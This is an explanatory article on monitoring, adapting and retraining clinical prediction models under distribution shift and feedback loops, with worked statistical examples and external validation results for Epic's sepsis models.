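To judge the model itself, a hospital needs to know how many flagged patients would have deteriorated without the alert. The most reliable method is to hide the predictions for a few randomly chosen patients. If the model is still as good as before, about 15 of 50 flagged patients (30%) should deteriorate when staff don't see their alerts. The standard error is 6.5 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish 30% from 15%. But treatment would have prevented deterioration in seven or eight of those 15 patients, and Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that the ethics of withholding predictions need examination.

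Statistical adjustment avoids this harm. If staff treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients early, each of the 20 untreated patients can represent five flagged patients. If six of the 20 deteriorate, the estimated rate of deterioration without early treatment is 30%. This works only if the records show why some patients went untreated. If doctors held back treatment from patients who looked well and the records didn't capture this, perhaps only two of the 20 would deteriorate, and the estimate would be too low, at 10%. If staff trust the model enough to treat everyone it flags, the rate can't be estimated this way because there are no untreated patients.

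*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several monitoring charts in simulations of a readmission model. A chart that ignored the feedback was sometimes the fastest to detect a real decline and sometimes among the slowest. Of the charts that adjusted for feedback, the most sensitive compared outcomes with the risk predicted under the treatment each patient received. This chart works even when some kinds of patients have no chance of receiving a given treatment, but it requires a model that predicts risk under each treatment, and a small miscalibrated subgroup can trigger an alarm. Randomizing treatment sped up detection only in some scenarios.

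Other designs measure whether the model and the staff's response to it help patients. In a cluster-randomized trial, some wards or hospitals use the model and others don't. Balcarcel and colleagues consider this the gold standard, but such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

A regression discontinuity design, as in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), needs no randomization. If alerts begin at a risk of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% are almost alike, but only those at 21% trigger an alert. The difference in their outcomes measures the effect of the alert and whatever treatment follows. The design gives little information about patients at much higher risk, and it fails if clinicians can alter the inputs to push a patient over the threshold.

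A simple comparison of outcomes before and after deployment takes less work than any of these designs, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

A hospital that mistakes the fall from 30% to 15% for decay may retrain the model on recent records, which can harm patients. The new model estimates a 15% risk for patients like the 100 flagged ones. If the alert threshold is 20%, it stops flagging them, they no longer receive early treatment, and their rate of deterioration returns to 30%. In the artificial lung example, retraining lowers the predicted survival of transplant patients from 9% to zero, because none received the treatment that might have saved them.

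*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to estimate the damage. The researchers simulated how often clinicians followed a mortality model and how well their interventions worked. After one retraining on the altered outcomes, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. A mortality model developed after a kidney injury model was in use lost 8% to 15%, so one model's alerts can also spoil the training data for another. The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about clinicians' behaviour that a hospital can rarely check in advance.

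The Toronto simulation could not reveal this problem, because it used past records and its alerts never reached a doctor. In live use, even if the detector correctly found a new mix of patients, the update would still train the model on outcomes that earlier alerts had changed. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes one of the simulation study's researchers recommending that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected. Developers need such a record to tell which outcomes to adjust before they retrain, although it doesn't show what would have happened to those patients without the alert.

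## Adapting a model to a new hospital or period

When monitoring shows that a model's predictions no longer fit a hospital's patients, developers can adapt the model instead of withdrawing it. The methods differ mainly in the data they require from the new setting. The simplest requires only the new outcome rate, others use unlabelled records, and the most data-intensive require outcomes for thousands of local patients.

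### Correcting for a new outcome rate

A model trained where 10% of patients die will overestimate risk at a hospital where 5% die. If only the death rate differs, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. It splits a patient's odds of death into two factors:

odds of death given x = [p(x | dies) / p(x | survives)] × [p(dies) / p(survives)]

Label shift changes only the second factor, so

new odds = old odds × (new outcome odds / old outcome odds)

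A predicted risk of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Moving from 10% to 5% mortality multiplies these odds by (5/95) / (10/90) = 0.47. The new odds are 0.20, a risk of about 17%.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this adjustment for clinical scores. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that developers often create label shift by over-representing a rare outcome in the training data. If a model was trained on equal numbers of cases and controls, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 5% in a population where 5% have the outcome.

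The correction can do harm if the death rate changed for another reason. In the earlier example, 30% of patients at both hospitals have low blood pressure. Suppose now that faster treatment at the second hospital cuts the death rate in that group from 24% to 7.3% and leaves the other patients' risk at 4%. Overall mortality then falls from 10% to 5%.

| Patients | Original prediction | Corrected prediction | True risk at the second hospital |
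|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 24% | 13% | 7.3% |
| Others | 4% | 1.9% | 4% |

The corrected risk is still too high for the first group and is now half the true risk for the others, whose original predictions were right.

Such mixtures are common. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, note that during the COVID-19 pandemic the share of positive patients changed together with treatment, patients' ages and the virus itself. The outcome's definition can also differ. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), unlabelled data did not reveal when one site's labelling standard lacked a class, and the investigators had to learn this from the site's documentation.

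### Estimating the outcome rate without outcomes

If outcomes arrive late, a hospital can estimate their frequency from the model's predictions, as long as the shift is a pure label shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) identifies two main approaches, one based on the confusion matrix and the other on expectation-maximization (EM).

The confusion matrix approach uses the model's known error rates. If a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, and a share π of patients have the outcome, then

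share flagged = 0.80π + 0.15(1 − π)

If the model flags 18.25% of new patients, the estimate of π is 5%. With 1,000 patients, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and it also depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If specificity at the new hospital were actually 0.90, the model would flag 13.5% of patients and the formula would give an impossible rate of −2.3%.

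EM starts from the old outcome rate and averages the predicted risks of the new patients. It treats that average as the new rate, corrects every prediction to match and repeats. In this example, if EM uses only whether the model flags each patient, its successive estimates are 10%, 8.9%, 8.1% and 7.5%, and they eventually settle at 5%. Stopping after the first average would leave the estimate much too close to the old rate. EM needs calibrated probabilities, which modern neural networks often don't provide. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that EM performed very well, without retraining, when the probabilities were suitably calibrated first.

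On clinical tables, correcting for the outcome rate has worked better than methods borrowed from images. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested both on TableShift, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A neural network for readmission scored 61.1% without adaptation and between 54.9% and 61.1% with six earlier test-time methods. The paper's own method recalibrates each prediction and then corrects for an estimated outcome rate. It raised CatBoost from 63.4% to 65.4% on readmission, from 81.4% to 82.6% on ICU mortality and from 50.0% to 62.8% on lead in children's blood. A model that predicts "no" for everyone scores 50%, so a lower alert threshold might have produced much of the gain on lead.

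A change in the outcome rate can also cause methods that adapt the network itself to fail. Garg and colleagues tested 13 of these methods on 14 data sets, including one on readmission in different periods of MIMIC. Many methods helped when the outcome rate stayed the same, but most did worse than the unadapted model when the rate changed sharply. The researchers restored performance by balancing the outcome groups during training, using predicted labels for the new patients, and then correcting the final predictions for the estimated outcome rate. They simulated the changes in outcome rate by resampling, and only two of the data sets were tabular. Changes in the outcome rate don't explain every failure, though, and adversarial alignment had also added almost nothing on MIMIC-IV.

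### Weighting old patients to resemble new ones

Under covariate shift, developers with unlabelled records from the new hospital can retrain the model on the old patients, giving each one the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Because p(y|x) is the same at both hospitals, the weighted loss on old patients has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on new ones:

Σ p_old(x) · w(x) · loss(x) = Σ p_new(x) · loss(x)

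The weights usually come from a classifier that distinguishes old patients from new ones, as in WhyShift. If developers train it on equal numbers of both, a patient's weight is c(x) / (1 − c(x)), where c(x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the patient is new.

The main difficulty with reweighting the old hospital's patients is variance, because a few patients can receive most of the weight. A common measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If 5% of the old hospital's patients and 40% of the new hospital's are over 80, the weights are 8 for the over-80s and 0.63 for everyone else, and 1,000 patients from the old hospital have an effective sample size of about 280. The loss can be extreme with many columns. If each of 50 independent, normally distributed columns differs in its mean by 0.3 standard deviations between the hospitals,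 20,000 patients have an effective sample size of about 220. Capping the weights reduces the variance but leaves some of the shift uncorrected. If the old hospital treated nobody over 80, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) applied a version of this idea to US insurance claims from patients with coronary artery disease. Diagnosis codes in the US changed from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. The researchers translated the old codes and kept only their first three characters. They then weighted the earlier patients so that the frequency of each code and the average output of an autoencoder matched those of patients from the last three months of 2015. The weighting used the later patients' codes but not their outcomes.

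They tested six neural networks on patients from 2016 onward, predicting heart failure and stroke 90, 180 and 360 days ahead. Weighting raised the area under the precision-recall curve in all 36 comparisons, but only by 0.002 to 0.020. The scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, and chance would give about 0.5 because there was one control for every case.

A network trained only on the few records from after the change did much worse. For predicting heart failure 360 days ahead, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.66 when the training data included the weighted earlier patients. The comparison does not include a network trained with unweighted earlier patients, so the gain may come mainly from having more data. The method also treats a change in coding as if the patients had changed. If doctors began using a code for milder cases, the relation between the code and heart failure would change too,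 and weighting would not correct for that.

### Adjusting the model to each patient

Test-time training goes further and changes the network's weights for each new patient. It relies on a self-supervised task, meaning one whose answers are already in the record, such as predicting a hidden heart rate from the other values. Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, developed a version called AdaTTT to predict which intensive-care patients will need a ventilator within 24 hours. It works as follows:

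1. During training, an encoder converts a patient's record into a vector of features, z. One part of the network predicts ventilation from z. Another reconstructs the record after the software has replaced some of its values with values drawn from other patients.
2. The software hides a column more often if it matters more for predicting ventilation, so that the encoder gets most practice on the relevant columns.
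3. Training also places four prototypes among the features, each representing a cluster of similar patients.
4. For a new patient, the software again hides some values and adjusts the encoder to reconstruct them better. The part that predicts ventilation stays fixed.
5. A second penalty pulls the new patient's features towards the prototypes.
6. After five adjustments the network makes its prediction, and the software restores the original weights before the next patient.

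The quantity to be minimized for each patient is

reconstruction error + λ · Σ γ_ij ‖z_i − p_j‖²

The second term comes from optimal transport, which moves one set of points onto another while keeping the total distance as small as possible. Here it moves the patient's features and three noisy copies of them onto the four prototypes p_j, and γ_ij is the share of point i that goes to prototype j. The copies can be matched to the more distant prototypes, so the real features don't have to resemble all four, which is why the alignment is called partial.

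Lu and Nemati trained the model on 24,943 stays at one site from 2016 to 2023 and compared AdaTTT with eight earlier methods. The table gives AUROCs.

| Test patients | Needed a ventilator | No adaptation | Eight earlier methods | AdaTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same site, 2024 | 104 of 1,835 | 0.840 | 0.822–0.843 | 0.850 |
| Second site | 141 of 2,564 | 0.838 | 0.820–0.838 | 0.841 |
| MIMIC-IV | 244 of 2,069 | 0.753 | 0.743–0.766 | 0.772 |

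AdaTTT did best everywhere, but its gains over no adaptation were only 0.004 to 0.019. On MIMIC-IV, it recovered about a fifth of the performance difference from the original site. The reported standard errors reflect variation between repeated runs of the adaptation, not which patients were included. With 104 ventilated patients, an AUROC near 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.025, though the difference between two methods can be estimated more precisely when both are tested on the same patients.

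Adapting a model by default is risky because it can lower performance. At each of the first two sites, seven of the eight earlier methods scored below the unadapted model. AdaTTT also scored below the unadapted model on all three data sets when it hid columns at random instead of by importance. Keeping the adjustments from one patient to the next raised performance on two of the data sets at first, but performance fell as more patients arrived.

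Lu and Nemati acknowledge that AdaTTT may be sensitive to extreme concept shift, such as a change in clinical practice. Learning to reconstruct patients' records better doesn't teach the model that doctors at the new hospital put patients on ventilators later. Their theory is of limited help here, since it only bounds the error rate by half the uncertainty (entropy) about the outcome that remains after the self-supervised task. If the model learned nothing about ventilation at the second site from that task, the bound would be about 15%, whereas predicting "no" for everyone gives an error of 5.5%.

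### Low blood pressure during surgery

During an operation, outcomes arrive within minutes, so a model can also learn from its recent errors, such as those in a blood pressure forecast made 15 minutes ago. But dangerous drops in pressure are rare, and patients respond differently to anaesthesia and drugs. *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used data from Seoul in which low pressure made up 12.6% of the samples, and most patients had it for less than a tenth of the operation. A model that adapts to half an hour of stable pressure tends to forecast that the pressure will stay stable.

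Li and colleagues therefore also train on examples from other patients. They divide past recordings into segments with and without low pressure and group similar ones. During surgery, the software retrieves the three segments most similar to each of the patient's recent ones, allowing for differences in timing. It makes small random changes to the retrieved segments, then briefly trains the model on them and the patient's own history.

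The method helped more when the model did not already fit the data well. For a forecasting model already fine-tuned on the Seoul data, it raised the F1 score, which combines the share of episodes detected with the share of warnings that are right, from 64.6% to 65.7%. Two simpler forms of test-time training changed the score by 0.1 points or less. At a second hospital, the same type of model without fine-tuning improved from 56.1% to 63.8%. Using random segments from other patients gave almost no gain there, so choosing similar segments mattered.

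This second result required recordings from 910 other patients at that hospital. A team with that much local data could have fine-tuned the model instead, but the test at the second hospital did not compare the method with a fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues also caution that the method may help less for a patient unlike anyone in the stored recordings.

### Recalibrating with a few hundred outcomes

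Once some local outcomes are known, developers can adjust the predictions to fit them. Logistic recalibration replaces each predicted log-odds with

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Intercept recalibration estimates only the intercept a. It has the same form as the label-shift correction but uses observed outcomes instead of an assumed rate. The slope b corrects predictions that are too extreme or too moderate. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a risk of 5% becomes 11% and a risk of 90% becomes 82%. Refitting re-estimates all the model's coefficients.

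*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* notes that changing the intercept alone is usually not enough if the original model came from a small sample, because that model is probably overfitted. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises that coefficients may need to be re-estimated for variables whose effects differ at the new hospital. It also recommends measuring the original model's performance on the new data before changing the model.

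In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how many outcomes these updates need. They fitted a 14-question score to a 2015 survey of US students, about 10% of whom reported a suicide attempt, and applied it to four later surveys. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four.

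Intercept recalibration produced good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 new outcomes, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. With 250, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. A sample of 250 students contains about 25 attempts, which is few for estimating all the coefficients. Even the average risk is uncertain at that size, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 14%. Hospital records may be less stable than survey questions, but the number of events also limits what can be estimated from them. For example, a hospital where 2% of patients die would need 5,000 patients to observe 100 deaths.

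Small hospitals have trouble even with simple updates such as recalibration. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* studied a readmission index at an academic hospital in Tennessee and its two satellite hospitals in mainly rural areas. The satellites struggled to recalibrate the index with their own data, but augmenting those data could help.

### Fine-tuning on a few dozen patients

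Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on local outcomes. The network in *PULSE-ICU* (2025), pretrained on MIMIC-IV, had an average AUROC of only about 0.65 on outside databases before any local training. After fine-tuning on 30% of the local data, it beat networks trained from scratch on all the local data, except on the much larger eICU database.

Developers have to choose which network to start from and how many of its weights to change, and both choices are hard to make well from a small sample. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) automates them for models that mainly use bedside waveforms, such as heart tracings. It starts from four saved versions (checkpoints) of a network trained on MIMIC-III. One is general, and the others specialize in deterioration, circulation or breathing.

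A recipe combines a checkpoint, the set of weights to update, a way of sampling and weighting patients' data, and the type of input. AutoAdapt trains each valid recipe on some of the local patients and tests it on the rest. It also considers how closely the checkpoint's original task resembles the new one and how much the inputs differ. It then combines the recipes with weights

final weights = ρ × estimated weights + (1 − ρ) × default recipe

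where ρ is between 0 and 1. A low ρ means that the apparent advantage depends on too few patients. With one positive patient, ρ is zero and the default recipe remains in use.

Wang and colleagues tested AutoAdapt in an ICU at another hospital, with 64 labelled patients per task. Its mean AUROC over six tasks was 0.701, compared with 0.656 for the best competing method. Half of the 64 patients had the outcome. If 5% of patients have it, a hospital would have to check the outcomes of about 640 patients, ten times the sample size, to find those 32.

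On MIMIC-IV, with only one to six positive patients for adaptation, the reported mean AUROC was 0.877, against 0.585 for the best alternative. There is reason to doubt this result. The test sets contained only 6 to 24 positive patients, and pairing each checkpoint with simple classifiers had given average AUROCs of only 0.505 to 0.626. Wang and colleagues also used both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV while developing the method, and the two databases come from the same Boston hospital, so the test doesn't involve a new hospital.

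### Retraining and the choice of old records

Developers with plenty of local outcome data can refit the whole model, either on a schedule or when monitoring raises an alarm. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy beat leaving the model unchanged. Refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. Recalibration was also less sensitive to how often the model was updated.

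Including old records gives a model more patients to learn from, but those records reflect earlier practice. In simulations of survival models, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that refitting often failed when only the newest group of patients was available. It also cites a comparison of four time windows in which including more old data improved refitting on most measures but made no difference to recalibration. Old records are less useful when a software change makes them incompatible with new ones. In Boston, models retrained on raw item numbers recovered slowly after 2008, so developers should map the old and new codes to common concepts before deciding how many years of data to keep.

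Bayesian updating treats the old estimate as prior evidence, which avoids a fixed cut-off. Suppose a coefficient was 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and new patients alone give 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. Averaging the two estimates, each weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error, gives 0.44. This suits small samples, but if the relation has changed abruptly, the old evidence keeps the estimate too close to its previous value.

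### The local model that adaptation has to beat

An adapted model is useful only if it does better than a simple model trained on the hospital's own patients. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* distinguishes three situations by the number of local patients available. A hospital with very few should use the outside model unchanged, and one with more should refit that model to local data. Once a hospital has enough patients that the outside data no longer add any value, it should train its own model.

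*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison at three US health systems with 122,251 hospital stays. The main model is a network pretrained to predict the next event in a patient's record. The results are average AUROCs over 12 outcomes.

| Model | Trained at the same system | Trained at another system |
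|---|---|---|
| Pretrained event model | 0.810 | 0.785 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 |

Boosted trees trained locally did slightly better than the imported pretrained model and far better than imported trees. The pretrained model's performance dropped less than the trees' when transferred, but the comparison may favour it because the researchers appear to have fitted its final logistic regression to local outcomes. Pooling the training data from all three systems raised the pretrained model's AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816. Federated training, in which hospitals exchange model weights instead of records, did almost as well as pooling.

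Local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples. The average eICU hospital contributed about 970 stays in two years, so it would need about six years to reach 3,000, and by then its oldest records might be out of date. Adaptation therefore helps most at small hospitals and for new outcomes. A large hospital can train its own model or have a vendor tune one to its patients. Some do this with the sepsis model from Epic, which supplies record systems.

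### Risks of changing a model in use

An update can make a model worse, so a hospital needs to compare the new version with the old one on recent patients before switching. Ma and colleagues recommend reserving current data for this. If the sample is small, the test can detect only large failures. For example, with 1,000 patients and 50 deaths, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.035. If earlier alerts changed patients' outcomes, this can distort both the retraining and the comparison.

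Frequent updates can also change a patient's score when the patient's condition hasn't changed. In the earlier example, the confusion matrix estimate of a 5% outcome rate had a standard error of 1.9 points. An estimate one standard error too low or too high would turn the original prediction of 30% into 11% or 22%. With an alert threshold of 20%, the same record could trigger an alarm one month and not the next, which staff might reasonably read as improvement. Less frequent updates, based on more patients, reduce this problem but leave errors in place for longer.

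An update that helps on average can harm a small group. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for every patient. In a group of 900 patients 5% die, and in a group of 100 patients 15% die. Overall mortality is 6%, so intercept recalibration lowers all predictions to 6%. The error falls from 5 percentage points to 1 for the large group but rises from 5 to 9 for the small one. Checking each group separately would reveal this, but small groups have the fewest outcomes to check.

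Test-time training creates a different version of the model for every patient, so a validation study of one version doesn't cover the others. Developers can instead validate the updating procedure by fixing its rules in advance, then running both it and the unadapted model on past records in date order. A hospital would also need to store enough information to reproduce any score, in case a patient is harmed after a wrong prediction. This can conflict with privacy, and Lu and Nemati deliberately keep no record of the adjustments that AdaTTT makes for individual patients.

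## Evidence from deployed sepsis models

Independent teams have tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model in working hospitals. Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression with the same coefficients at every hospital. Version 2, released in 2022, uses boosted trees that a health system can train on its own records. Both versions update each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes. The score isn't a percentage risk, and each hospital chooses its own alert threshold. By Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

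### The same coefficients everywhere

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model with data from 405,000 encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a much lower AUROC, 0.63, for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so few patients could have benefited from the alerts.

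Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it produces fewer false alerts. But it also misses more cases and does not change the AUROC.

The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in two Houston emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that only 7.6% of version 1's alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, and that the model's sensitivity was 14.7%. Over the whole hospital stay, these figures rose to 31.4% and 41.5%, but half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset.

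*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools and compared the pooled results with Epic's own.

| Tool | Estimates pooled | Pooled AUROC | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 15 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
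| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, performed almost as well on average, so a vendor's model doesn't always do worse elsewhere. The index's results still ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

The pooled sepsis figure rests on three studies. One of them supplied nine of the 11 estimates. The other two come from Michigan and cover overlapping dates, so some hospitalizations were probably counted twice. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 is more useful to a hospital than the average.

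Differences between hospitals' patients may help explain this variation. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In Patel and colleagues' data from nine hospitals, the two with sepsis rates of about 12% had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while the seven with rates of 4% to 8% had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72. A higher sepsis rate alone can't lower the AUROC, so the likelier reason is that very sick patients without sepsis resemble patients with it.

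### Learning from clinicians' orders

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan investigators, gives two reasons for the poor result in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh thinks Epic's analysis used a different definition but wasn't wrong. The fall in AUROC to 0.63 therefore can't be attributed to distribution shift alone, because the outcome definition changed along with the hospital.

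Version 1 also uses antibiotics as an input. This can cause label leakage, in which the inputs already reveal that a clinician suspects the outcome. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations by cutting off the scores at progressively earlier points in the stay.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
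|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores that also came before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests. Before clinicians placed any of them, version 1 ranked patients no better than chance.

The model's dependence on orders explains only part of this drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, so much of the loss probably reflects how little information is available about a patient that early.

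Leakage of this kind would weaken a model even at the hospitals that supplied its training data, so it isn't itself a distribution shift. But hospitals also differ in when they order tests and drugs, as the lactate example showed, so the same inputs can make a model predict sepsis late and transfer poorly to other hospitals.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues followed version 2 across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting the day each system began using it. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The Michigan and Oregon data each come from one academic hospital, the Emory data from six hospitals in Georgia, and the MetroHealth data from a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients.

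| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who were flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients with sepsis (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
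| Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and did worse than version 2 at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. Version 2 kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the investigators counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

Even with version 2, at least 74% of flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

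### Borrowing another hospital's threshold

A hospital that adopts version 2 might copy the threshold of a hospital that already uses it. Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, 41 have sepsis, and the model finds about 25 of them at the threshold of 14. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would no longer flag patients whose highest score is between 14 and 36. If these patients made up half of the 25, the model would find only 12 or 13 of the 41.

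Using Michigan's threshold of 14 at Emory could give staff many more false alerts. At Emory's own threshold, the model flags about 60 patients without sepsis per 1,000 encounters. At Michigan's threshold, it would flag about 164 if its specificity fell to the 83% seen at Michigan.

A vendor's default threshold doesn't solve this. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluations of version 2, which would give a sensitivity below 60% at Michigan and above 60% at the other three systems.

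The best threshold can also vary within one health system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 of the model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in the northeastern US (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

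### Counting patients or counting predictions

The results above count each encounter once, by whether the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis or discharge, but staff see a series of alerts. Suppose a patient triggers alerts 5 and 98 hours after admission and develops sepsis at hour 100, while a patient who never develops sepsis triggers four. The PPV is 50% when counted by patient, since one of the two flagged patients develops sepsis. It is 17% when counted by alert, if an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within eight hours, since one of the six alerts meets that criterion.

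*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared patient-level and prediction-level evaluation on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals in the Tufts system near Boston. The study used the general form of version 2, without local tuning.

| Method | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| By patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
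| By prediction | 0.62 | 4% |
| By prediction, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 | not reported |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window that nobody could identify in advance, and ignored earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days), so they had less time to trigger a false alert.

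Hospitals mute repeated alerts to reduce interruptions for staff, but muting can hide a useful alert. For example, if a false alarm at hour 5 mutes the system until hour 13, and the patient develops sepsis at hour 15, staff never see a correct alert from hour 10.

Wong and colleagues also calculated AUROC by prediction and found values of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, well above the result at Tufts. Local tuning and the difference in method may each explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour after admission and averaged the results over the hours, whereas Wong and colleagues appear to have pooled predictions from all hours. Sepsis usually begins early, when scores are also highest, so high scores on arrival raise a pooled AUROC.

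Counting a sepsis model's results by patient suits a decision made once, such as adding someone to a watch list, but counting by prediction is better for alerts that interrupt a nurse. Over a four-hour horizon, staff in Wong and colleagues' study would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues scored 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians, then applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients. The PPVs below use thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

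| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

For the same patients and scores, the AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis, almost as much as it varied between Michigan and MetroHealth. The definitions also rank differently by AUROC than by PPV, partly because sepsis is more common under Sepsis-3.

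Two studies can define sepsis cases differently even when both use Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition based on organ dysfunction. Wong and colleagues required a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and a rise of two points in a detailed score of organ failure. Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter bedside score and required only orders for a culture and antibiotics. In both studies, a patient whom nobody treated for infection could not count as a sepsis case, so flagging a missed case would not count as a correct prediction.

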